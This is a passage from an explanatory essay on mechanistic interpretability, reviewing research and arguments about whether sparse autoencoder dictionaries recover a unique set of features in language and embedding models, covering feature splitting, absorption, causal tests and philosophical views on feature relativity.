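On a text about some other animal, the bird latent is off and the animal latent behaves as before. Both dictionaries are exact, and their latents fire on the same texts, but the two bird directions have a similarity of only 0.89. At λ = 1 the similarity falls to 0.71, just above the usual matching threshold of 0.7. With one of these dictionaries, adding the bird direction to an activation to make a model write about birds would also push the model away from animals. So even if the atomic theory is right, nested features have no unique directions, and comparing decoder directions may understate how much two runs agree.

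### Three tests on embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one, that dictionaries trained on different texts will share their common features, and that large enough dictionaries will contain parents as well as children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector (of 3,072 and 4,096 numbers respectively) for uses such as search. The researchers embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs at nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, raising k from 32 at the smallest sizes to 128 at the largest.

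In the first test, a latent counted as persistent if its direction had a one-to-one match, with a similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries were persistent. The table shows this figure and those for two other sizes. Its last column shows how many Gemini latents had a match in a dictionary of the same size trained with another seed.

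| Size | Larger dictionaries | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched under a new seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The well-known 70% figure comes from the most favourable of these three sizes. Even so, if larger dictionaries simply replaced broad latents with narrow ones, far fewer directions should survive five changes of size. At 32,768 latents, changing only the random seed loses nearly half of the directions, so most of the shortfall at that size has little to do with changing the dictionary size.

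Shared starting weights could have inflated the matches, as they may have in Google's Gemma 2 collection. Peng and colleagues set the seed separately for each run, though the paper doesn't list the values. When they retrained the three Gemini dictionaries with different seeds, the persistent shares were 57.2%, 72.7% and 48.8%, almost the same as before. Shared starting weights are therefore very unlikely to explain the result, at least for Gemini.

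According to the theory, the latents that don't persist should be rare ones, and they mostly are. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. But this pattern could arise even if there were no atoms. Common latents are also more consistent across seeds, and any method that learns from examples should do better on things that appear often in its data.

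Larger dictionaries also kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones while adding a long tail of narrow ones. By contrast, in k-means clustering, which assigns each text to exactly one group, every group shrank as the number of groups grew. These results are direct evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries just divide everything more finely, although the limit on active latents partly determines the shape of both curves.

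For the second test, the researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Any two dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For comparison, the researchers also computed each collection's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Two collections shared at most 15% of these, and usually about 1%, which shows that the overlap between dictionaries doesn't follow automatically from similar data. Principal components are an easy standard to beat, though, because they are known to shift with the data. Only two of the ten pairs of collections had no texts in common.

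The third test used hierarchies with known labels: the first one or two letters of a word, the country and continent of a city, and the classification of species from kingdom to genus. For each category, the researchers picked the single latent that best identified it on half of the data and scored it on the other half. At every level, from broad categories to narrow ones, average scores were highest for the largest dictionaries, with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For the cities, the researchers embedded questions such as which continent a city is in. Without the question, no dictionary reliably identified the continent.

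All of this evidence comes from data with one vector per text. The feature-splitting experiments on GPT-2, Gemma and Claude instead used the model's internal activations for every token, and Peng and colleagues call testing such activations the natural next step.

The paper also raises the possibility that different models share the same atoms. The researchers compared the two models' 131,072-latent dictionaries on the same texts. About 11,000 latents (8%) had a match in the other dictionary whose firing strength correlated with theirs at 0.7 or higher. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the share to about 21%. The postulate concerns one model at a time, so these low figures don't contradict it, but they give little support to a universal list of features.

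### Molecules

Some parent features disappeared in middle-sized dictionaries and came back in larger ones. For words starting with "a", the best latent's score fell as the Gemini dictionary grew, then rose again. Peng and colleagues explain this by treating latents in small dictionaries as molecules, which are mixtures of atoms that often occur together.

Their example has three perpendicular atoms, pet, cat and dog, and every text has "pet" with either "cat" or "dog", all at strength 1. What the dictionary learns depends on how many latents it can spare:

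- With one latent, the best direction is (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6. It fires on every pet, but it can't distinguish cats from dogs, which leaves a squared error of 0.5.
- With two latents, the best directions are (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2. The error is zero, but no latent fires on all pets.
- With three latents, the dictionary can have one for each atom. The error is again zero, and the pet latent is back.

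The same pattern appears among the real latents. The table groups words by their first two letters and shows the share of each group on which a latent fires. The composition treats the latents of the largest dictionary as if they were atoms and omits small components.

| Size | Main components | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 a + 0.11 as | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 0.92 a + 0.10 ah | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
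| 2,048 | 0.85 ab + 0.36 a | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.84 ap + 0.34 a | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 131,072 | a | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | ab | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The first of the 2,048-latent rows shows that a latent can pass the persistence test even when its meaning has changed, because its direction can stay the same. That latent points almost exactly along "a", so it would easily pass a threshold of 0.7, but it misses most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". When the researchers matched the 4,096-latent dictionaries by firing strength instead of by direction, the persistent share was 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

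Molecules could also explain the clusters of similar latents that Bricken and colleagues took for groups of very specific true features. The latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio would have similar directions because each includes a San Francisco atom. If so, the similarity should fade once a dictionary can separate the parts. Among the Gemini latents for words beginning with "a", the median similarity fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. Under this theory, narrow latents can be mixtures, as Leask and colleagues also hold, but larger dictionaries should undo the mixing without a second SAE.

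However, the pet example doesn't explain why a dictionary would move from two latents to three, because two already reconstruct everything with only one active at a time. A third helps only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately, as the hierarchical theorem assumes, or if some texts mention a pet that is neither a cat nor a dog.

The reappearance of parents is also not clearly an effect of size, because the largest dictionaries had four times as many active latents as the smallest. When the researchers retrained smaller dictionaries with k = 128, the dip disappeared. They conclude that the main cause of splitting may be too low a limit on active latents, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work on L0 would suggest. If so, splitting may be easier to avoid, but the result weakens the evidence for the prediction that parents vanish and return as a dictionary grows. The check is also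 incomplete, because the researchers retrained at 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents but not at 2,048, the size at which the table shows "a" breaking up.

In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, however, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the persistent share from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron. The theory requires the correct k but gives no way to calculate it, so the k that prevents splitting may not be the one that makes dictionaries agree most.

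### A theory in which hierarchies must split

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He studies the standard loss, squared error plus an L1 penalty, and ignores the encoder, so the feature strengths can take whatever values make the loss smallest. He asks what must be true of any dictionary that no small change can improve, without assuming anything about how the data arose.

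His main condition relates the angle between latents to when they fire. For two latents whose directions have a similarity of c, it simplifies to this: while the first latent is off, the second must cover a range that includes

strength of latent 2 / average strength of latent 2 = 1 − c

where the average is over all inputs. If the two fire independently, this is easy to satisfy. A latent that fires at strength 1 on 10% of inputs has an average of 0.1, so the ratio ranges from 0 to 10, while 1 − c is never more than 2. Mutually exclusive categories also pass at any angle, provided each is absent at least half the time.

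Suppose the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the ratio is always 0. The condition then requires c = 1, which would make the two directions identical, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both latents. It can instead have a separate latent for each breed, which is splitting, or a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on labradors, which is absorption. In both cases the latents are mutually exclusive. Dorrell shows that when "dog" doesn't fire on labradors, its direction has to include part of the labrador direction, much as in hedging.

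He checked an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when he ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia or on computer code. On French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The absence of violations on ordinary text fits the theory, but the condition is easy to meet. If the directions are perpendicular, "labrador" only has to fire at its average strength once while "dog" is off. The average strength of a rare latent is tiny, so even a near-perfect hierarchy could meet the condition.

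Dorrell also proves that, with an L1 penalty, splitting can continue almost indefinitely. As with blue squares, one latent pointing straight at an input needs less total strength than two combined to represent it. Given enough latents, the best dictionary has one for every ray of data, which is a line of points leading out from the offset b. Inputs within a distance λ of the offset need no latent. Splitting stops early only if the data lie on few rays. When he trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, it used four, one for each arm. If features combined in continuously varying proportions, almost every input would lie on a new ray.

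### What separates the two theories

The theories can both be correct, because they judge dictionaries differently. The identity for parents and children shows how. Let the animal and bird atoms both have strength 1, and allow λ to be negative as well. With the new bird direction rescaled to length 1, the choices compare as follows:

| λ | Animal latent | Bird latent | Total strength | Latents active |
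|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 2.62 | 2 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

All four reconstruct the activation perfectly. An L1 penalty is lowest for the last row, in which the bird latent has absorbed "animal". A rule that allows two active latents and doesn't penalise their strength ranks all four equally.

Peng and colleagues break this tie by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. If a text has "animal" at 0.3 and "bird" at 0.9, then λ = −1 would require the animal latent to fire at −0.6, which is impossible. Absorption therefore causes errors, and only λ ≥ 0 remains exact. Whether real features behave this way is an empirical question. In the spelling example, the model would have to represent "short" more strongly than "starts with S" on some inputs.

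Even under that assumption, an L1 penalty favours some absorption of the parent. Suppose the bird latent takes over a small fraction ε of the animal part. The penalty falls roughly in proportion to ε. Errors occur only on texts where "animal" is too weak to be reduced by that much. As ε shrinks, these texts become rarer and the errors smaller, so a small enough step towards absorption always lowers the loss. The theories differ mainly in whether they assume a penalty on activation strength or a limit on the number of active latents.

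They also allow different dictionaries. Dorrell's limiting case can contain thousands of nearly parallel latents, one for each ray. The atomic theory excludes such a dictionary because it covers only learned dictionaries that are as free of redundancy as the atoms. TopK training doesn't enforce this condition, so an actual TopK SAE could learn a dictionary to which the recovery principle doesn't apply, even if the model's representation satisfied the postulate.

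For a large enough dictionary, the theories predict different outcomes. Adding latents should never bring back a lost parent under an L1 penalty, but it should when the limit on active latents is at least K. Under the atomic theory, the heavy absorption in the BatchTopK dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B could be due to a limit below K, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method suggests a much higher L0 for one layer of that model. But a missing parent in any dictionary could be explained the same way, so missing parents can't count against the theory without an independent way to measure K.

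## Does the model's own computation pick out one set?

The uniqueness theorems are only about activations. Someone who thinks a model has one true set of features could reply that the real features are the ones the model uses, whatever dictionary an analyst trains. If so, researchers could find them by changing parts of an activation and seeing how this affects the later layers.

### What counts as use

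In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property.

They make "use" precise with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model correctly describes a complicated one. A translation τ turns each state of the network into a state of the simple model, and each change i to the network corresponds to a change ω(i) to the simple model. The description is correct if, for every change in a chosen set,

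τ(network after change i) = simple model after change ω(i)

The test for a single feature, such as "this text is in French", is whether raising or lowering it changes later computation as its description predicts.

A latent that fires on French text but doesn't affect the model's later computation fails this test. But the test would pick out one set of features only if it also ruled out every other set.

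### A tie, and how a threshold breaks it

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (4, 1), and the rest of the network just adds them, giving 5. Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths 4 and 1. Dictionary B has the directions (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which are longer than 1 only to keep the numbers whole. Its strengths are 3 and 2:

3 × (2, −1) + 2 × (−1, 2) = (4, 1)

Raising any of these four strengths by 1 raises the output by 1. Both dictionaries correctly predict the effect of every change, so no experiment on the output can provide evidence for one over the other.

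Now suppose the next layer has two neurons with thresholds, so that the output is ReLU(h₁ − 3) + ReLU(h₂ − 3), where h₁ and h₂ are the two numbers in the activation. The table shows what happens when the first latent's strength rises by 1.

| Dictionary | First strength | Second strength | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 → 5 | 1 | (4, 1) → (5, 1) | 1 → 2 |
| A | 4 → 5 | 7 | (4, 7) → (5, 7) | 5 → 6 |
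| B | 3 → 4 | 2 | (4, 1) → (6, 0) | 1 → 3 |
| B | 3 → 4 | 5 | (1, 7) → (3, 6) | 4 → 3 |

In dictionary A, the effect of the first latent doesn't depend on the second, but in dictionary B, the same change to one latent can raise the output by 2 or lower it by 1, depending on the other. The threshold therefore gives us a reason to prefer A, but only if we want to describe latents one at a time. A formula that includes the strengths of both of B's latents still predicts every output exactly.

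Different neurons can also favour different dictionaries. In the coloured-shapes example, a neuron that computes ReLU(blue + square − 1) fires only when both features are present. A single "blue square" latent is enough to predict this neuron, whereas a dictionary with separate "blue" and "square" latents needs both. A second neuron that reads only "blue" is easier to predict from the separate latents. The computation of a model with both neurons therefore doesn't favour either dictionary overall. A real layer has thousands of neurons reading different directions, and taking each direction as a feature would lead back to the polysemantic neurons that SAEs were supposed to replace.

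### Training on the model's predictions

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, built part of the causal criterion into training. They trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on GPT-2 Small in three ways, all with an L1 penalty:

- **Local** training reconstructs the activation, as usual.
- **End-to-end** training runs the rest of the model on the SAE's output and tries to match the model's original predictions. It doesn't penalise a poor reconstruction of the activation.
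- **End-to-end training with downstream reconstruction** also tries to match the original activations in later layers.

The model itself stayed fixed throughout. The researchers then compared three SAEs at layer 6 that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| Training | L0 | Working latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
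| End-to-end with downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAEs needed at most about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs. Ordinary SAEs therefore seem to use many latents to represent details of the activation that hardly affect the model's predictions.

The end-to-end dictionaries also seemed to split features less. Braun and colleagues measured how similar each latent's direction was to that of its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. They treat this as an imperfect proxy for splitting, since related features can also have similar directions. The average similarity was 0.17 higher in the local dictionary than in the end-to-end one, and 0.04 higher than in the one with downstream reconstruction.

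Preserving the model's output is not enough to pick out one set of features. End-to-end SAEs trained with different seeds learned quite different latents. Their outputs also led to very different activations in later layers, even though the final predictions were similar, so the model may have reached those predictions through a different computation.

Adding downstream reconstruction made the latents reproducible again, but some of them still pointed in very different directions from any latent in the local dictionary. Each of these two training objectives therefore gives similar results across seeds, but the features they produce are partly different.

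### Decomposing the computation

Other methods try to describe what a layer does, not just the activations it produces. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that reads the input to an MLP and predicts its output. It has a dictionary of latents, so it can split features as an SAE can. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents on a small language model. The number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, and a comparison of their directions indicated that the larger dictionaries were splitting old features rather than finding new ones.

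Parameter decomposition instead divides up the model's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for parts that add up to the original weights, are individually simple, and are needed only a few at a time. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) makes this cheaper by breaking each weight matrix W into very simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Piece c measures how much of the direction v_c is in the incoming activation and writes that much of u_c. The paper presents this as a possible answer to feature splitting and suggests defining a "feature" in terms of the mechanisms in the weights.

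Bushnaq and colleagues extended this approach and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. For each token, a second network estimates how important each piece is, from 0 to 1. Removing any combination of pieces with importance 0, wholly or partly, must leave the model's output unchanged. Training includes an adversarial search for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

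A small example shows why this discourages splitting. Suppose the model has one mechanism of strength 1 that handles "the" in every context. A decomposition could try to replace it with one piece for algebra and another for physics, each of strength 1. Because the pieces must add up to the original weights, it would also need a third piece of strength −1. On algebra text, only the algebra piece would count as important, but the other two could be on to any degree. If their settings are m₂ and m₃, the total strength is

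1 + m₂ − m₃

The total strength can be anything from 0 to 2 when it should always be 1, so the adversary would expose the split. Two pieces of strength 0.5 would add up to 1 without a third, but the description would need both on every "the", which would make it less sparse.

The results are the best evidence so far that the number of pieces used to decompose a language model can stop growing. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from about 19,000 to 156,000, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy remained about the same. They report the same pattern in every other model they decomposed, including a smaller language model and toy models with known mechanisms.

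But this does not establish a natural number of parts. The count of 6,500 to 7,000 includes pieces that are active at least once per million tokens, and a different threshold gives 9,972 working pieces in the main decomposition. Some mechanisms may need several pieces, and when the researchers group pieces into larger components, a setting they choose affects the number of groups. They acknowledge they have no principled general measure of how simple a piece is. Even if the count is stable across runs, the pieces themselves could differ.

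The decomposition is also only approximately correct. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary could also find supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps. The researchers would like more robustness, but they don't think it should be perfect, because an adversary can combine tiny accidental effects from many unused pieces. They haven't settled how much is enough.

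Larger models may be harder to decompose this way. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that in models larger than the four-layer one, the method produces pieces that are hard to interpret and work poorly for editing the model.

### Counting rival explanations

In very small networks, researchers can check every candidate explanation instead of relying on training to find one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on logic tasks. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

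They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate variables. To test this causally, they replaced those neurons' values with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their variables to the neurons.

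Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of matches that passed the causal test rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which has to do many things with the same neurons, allows fewer explanations than a network with a single task. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their behaviour.

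These totals overstate the number of fundamentally different explanations, because many place the same algorithm in different neurons. The circuit test removes everything outside the circuit at once, whereas the test Bushnaq and colleagues use also requires the output to be preserved under every partial removal. Their stricter test might reject many of the 85 circuits. Still, the 159 matches show that a perfect score on a causal test doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, even in a network with six hidden neurons.

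### When the translation can be anything

The translation between the network and the simple model can create an apparent match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task if the translation can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. The proof covers changes that use values the network could reach on some input.

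The experiments went further than the theorem. They tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the task is to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear translation, swapping this variable between sentences changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. This happened even in models with random weights that couldn't do the task, because the translation had effectively learned the task itself.

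Linear translations were more informative. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, their success rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability. An SAE's decoder is similarly restricted, because each latent can add only one fixed direction. The theorem shows that a causal test depends on an assumption about how models store information, but because of this restriction it doesn't show that every SAE dictionary would pass one. Sutter and colleagues think linear translations may be the right choice, but say they can't formally justify this.

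Testing translations on new inputs may help tell good ones from bad ones. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the flexible translation failed. Geiger and colleagues accept that a match under an unrestricted translation can count as an implementation, but argue that it is a good explanation only if it helps predict what the system will do in new cases.

In one example, a system sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm judges each pair and then compares the judgements. Another circuit might store only its judgement of the first pair and the final answer. Those two values determine the judgement of the second pair, so a suitable translation makes the circuit match the obvious algorithm. But if the system really judges each pair separately, it should still answer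 correctly when arrows replace the objects in one pair, provided it can recognise whether two arrows match. A translation fitted only to the original objects gives no reason to expect that.

One test of whether a latent is a feature is how well it predicts the model's behaviour on text unlike the text used to choose it. A French latent that works on novels, contracts and chat messages is a better candidate than one that works only on novels. However, a broad French latent and several narrower ones could all pass this test.

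### Which choices remain

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove a more exact result about what causal tests cannot determine. They assume that each concept depends on its own block of numbers in the representation. Any reversible change of coordinates within a block, or any move of the numbers to new positions, preserves every causal description built on those blocks. Any change that mixes the blocks breaks at least one such description, though it may preserve others.

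If the days of the week occupy a plane, for example, causal tests on the whole plane could show that the model uses it to represent the day. They would not pick out one pair of directions within the plane, because a rotated pair works equally well, provided the researcher rotates the interventions to match. *Structuring Sparsity* likewise treats a whole block as the unit.

The theorem takes the blocks as given, so it doesn't show how to find them. The right variables can't always be recognised by how simple they are to change. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and an analyst instead uses y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 looks unnatural in terms of the y variables, because it means copying y₂ into y₁. But setting y₁ to 0 looks just as unnatural in terms of the x variables, because it means copying x₂ into x₁. Choosing between the two pairs would require some further fact, such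 as which variable a later neuron takes as input.

Causal evidence can rule out latents that have no effect, and thresholds in later layers can give reason to prefer some directions over others. Testing many combinations of interventions can reveal narrow components that are artifacts of the decomposition. More than one set of features remains possible where later layers only add their inputs, where several directions work together as a block, and where different parts of the model use the same activation differently.

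The question also stays open when sets of features differ in their level of detail. Geiger and colleagues point out that a single program can be correctly described as gradient descent, as Adam (a version of gradient descent), and as Adam with a certain learning rate. These descriptions are compatible because each predicts the effects of changes at its own level. A latent for San Francisco and a set of latents for its landmarks could both be correct in the same way.

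## Is there a fact about which features a model has?

Experiments can rule out many descriptions of a model and still leave more than one set of features that fits. One of those sets might be the true one, even if nobody can yet recognise it. Or there might be no true set, because a model has features only once an analyst has chosen how to divide it up.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things researchers mean by "feature". The vehicle is the part of the network that carries information, such as a direction. The content is what the information is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Whether a model has one true set of features is a question about vehicles. Two people could agree about which vehicles a model has and still disagree about what each one represents.

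### An argument that features are relative

The case for relativity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Different choices of dictionary size, seed, objective, architecture and data give different dictionaries.
2. These dictionaries describe the model equally well.
3. Nothing in the model favours one of them over the others.
4. Therefore, a model has features only relative to a choice.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong, but it covers only part of each dictionary. Two runs on GPT-2 typically share about three quarters of their latents by decoder direction, and many latents in embedding models persist as the dictionary grows. Some of the remaining differences may be failures of training. Paulo and Belrose attribute the effect of the seed to the many local optima in the SAE's loss, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Two runs can stop at different local optima even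 if a better solution exists.

Premise 2 depends on what "equally well" means. Researchers usually compare reconstruction error and how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, and neither measure detects absorption. A dictionary whose "S" latent doesn't fire on "short" can reconstruct the activation perfectly and still misdescribe how the model handles the word. Two dictionaries can therefore tie on reconstruction even if one describes the model better. In practice, most dictionaries that tie are also incomplete descriptions, since SAEs leave part of every activation unexplained.

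Some dictionaries do tie exactly, however. Eight latents spaced evenly around a circle of hues reconstruct the circle equally well if they are all rotated by the same angle. Activation can also be divided between a parent and child feature in many ways without any error. Premise 2 therefore holds for only some pairs of dictionaries.

Premise 3 is the hardest to assess, because a model consists of more than the activations at one layer. A threshold in the next layer can make one pair of directions much simpler to work with than another. But a layer has thousands of neurons, and the simplest directions can differ from one neuron to another. The model may therefore give us reason to prefer particular features without giving us reason to prefer any complete dictionary.

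Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow for every feature. Suppose three dictionaries fit a model equally well and nothing else favours one of them. Each contains a French latent, a legal latent and one latent that the other two lack. The claim that the model has a French feature is then true whichever dictionary we use, and only claims about the three unshared latents depend on the choice. Every feature would be relative only if each one were missing from at least one acceptable dictionary, and nobody has shown this. The 96 GPT-2 runs suggest otherwise, since about half the latents recurred in nearly all of them, though those runs varied only the seed.

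### Missing evidence and missing facts

Premise 3 could seem true either because no set of features is privileged in the model, or because one set is privileged in a way that nobody has detected.

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about language. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still attached to the rabbit. Pointing can't show which one the speaker means. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating "same", and a different translation of "same" would make the answer fit "undetached rabbit part" just as well. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. In "Ontological Relativity"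 (1968), he extended the point to theories in general, arguing that we can say what objects a theory is about only relative to some way of translating it into another theory.

Two dictionaries can be related in the same way as "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". Suppose the rest of a network only adds up the numbers in its activation. If two dictionaries both reconstruct that activation, no experiment on the output can distinguish them, provided that the analyst adjusts the interventions to match each dictionary. This adjustment corresponds to the linguist's new translation of "same".

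Quine's linguist can observe only the speaker's behaviour, whereas researchers can read every weight in a network and record every activation. This makes it easier to tell whether they disagree about a model's features because they lack evidence or because there is no fact to find. They currently lack evidence if unlimited text, computing power and experiments would settle the disagreement. If it would continue even then, the network probably contains no further fact to find.

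| Disagreement | Would unlimited experiments end it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have its own feature for country names in Supreme Court citations, which one run found and another missed? | Probably, by testing whether later layers use it separately | Evidence |
| Which of two rotated sets of eight latents divides the hues correctly? | No, if later layers treat all hues alike | A fact |
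| Is San Francisco one feature or eleven? | Only once someone has defined what counts as one feature | A definition |

The last kind of case is common. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" could be simple as well. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind at the time, argues that such concepts seem simple only until people look closely. Barez and colleagues use a definition under which a feature predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it, so both "dog" and "greyhound" would count. Under a definition based on the shortest description, only one might count.

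An exact definition of "feature" can make a model's set of features depend less on the analyst's choices. If a feature is an entry in the dictionary with the shortest description under a given code, there may be a single right set, even if nobody can compute it. Another definition may give a different set, so the answer then depends on the analyst's choice of definition instead of the SAE's settings.

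### Why relative doesn't mean arbitrary

The speed of a train is 100 km/h relative to the track and zero relative to a seated passenger. Neither is the train's one true speed, but each is a fact once the reference point is chosen. Similarly, an SAE's dictionary depends on the analyst's choice of size, sparsity rule, layer, text and seed, but once these are fixed, the network's activations largely determine what the SAE learns. When researchers kept these choices the same but gave GPT-2 random weights, far fewer latents were stable.

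Neuroscientists face the same issue with single neurons. They say a neuron has mixed selectivity if its firing depends on more than one of the variables in an experiment. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning, fit this description. Suppose a neuron fires at a rate of x + y, where x is how far to the right a spot of light appears and y is how far up. An experimenter who records x and y will call the neuron mixed. Another, who records the spot's position along the two diagonals, x + y and x − y, will call it pure, because its firing depends on only one of them. The label depends on which variables the experimenter chose, even though both experimenters observe the same firing rate and could predict each other's measurements exactly.

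Some findings hold whatever choices the analyst makes. In a 1981 essay on robustness, the philosopher William Wimsatt proposed testing whether something is real by checking whether several independent methods detect it. Each method can go wrong, but methods that work differently are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. He also warned that agreement means little if the methods share a hidden source of error. Two SAEs that started from the same seed are not independent in this sense, and neither are 96 runs with the same objective.

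The "starts with S" direction in Gemma 2 2B does better on Wimsatt's test. A probe trained with labels, an SAE trained without them and an experiment on the model's spelling all support it. These methods have different weaknesses, so a shared error is unlikely. Robustness is a matter of degree and applies to one feature at a time, so researchers can have good evidence that a model represents first letters without having a complete dictionary, or even believing that one exists.

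### One true set of features

The most ambitious position is that a model has one true set of features and that better SAEs are getting closer to it. On this view, splitting, absorption and seed dependence are errors caused by dictionaries that are too small, overly tight limits on how many latents can be active, or too little training.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give the most developed case for this position in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They explain it with a game in which a player must describe daily life using very few words. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning might invent the word "sidewalktree". But a tree alone would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The player would do better with "tree" and "sidewalk", which also work in other combinations. If the things to be described are varied enough, all players who use as few words as possible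 will end up with the same vocabulary. The researchers suggest that this may be why human languages have words for so many of the same concepts.

They also found a latent that behaves like "sidewalktree". In the 4,096-latent dictionary for Google's embedding model, one latent fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the robots in the *Transformers* films. The 131,072-latent dictionary has a separate latent for each. The small dictionary had apparently merged them because it had too few latents. If enlarging a dictionary always separated merged features like this, dictionaries would converge as they grew.

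Smith objects that larger dictionaries need not converge on anything meaningful. With enough latents, an SAE could have one for every text in its training data. If there were a true set of features, he would expect some visible change when a dictionary reached the right size and settings, such as a sudden bend in its error curve. He wrote in the discussion of his essay that he knew of no evidence for such a change, even in toy models.

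Defenders can reply that the atomic theory rules out a latent for every text, because it excludes dictionaries full of nearly identical directions. Researchers have since found the kind of change Smith was looking for in some toy models. For example, the feature count levels off in networks trained on parity tasks. They have not yet found anything as clear in a language model.

The reply also assumes that the model meets the conditions that exclude redundant dictionaries, and researchers would need evidence that the model's own representation does. Even then, the true set would uniquely determine when each feature is present but not always its direction, because nested features have no unique directions.

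### Fixed structure, optional coordinates

A second position is that the facts are about larger structures, such as subspaces, curves and hierarchies, and that individual latents are like coordinates laid over them. If mapmakers had drawn the line of zero longitude through Paris instead of Greenwich, every longitude would be different, but the distance from London to Rome would be the same.

The arithmetic is just as simple for activations. Take the points (3, 4) and (3, 0), and describe them with two different pairs of perpendicular directions:

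| Directions | First point | Second point | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
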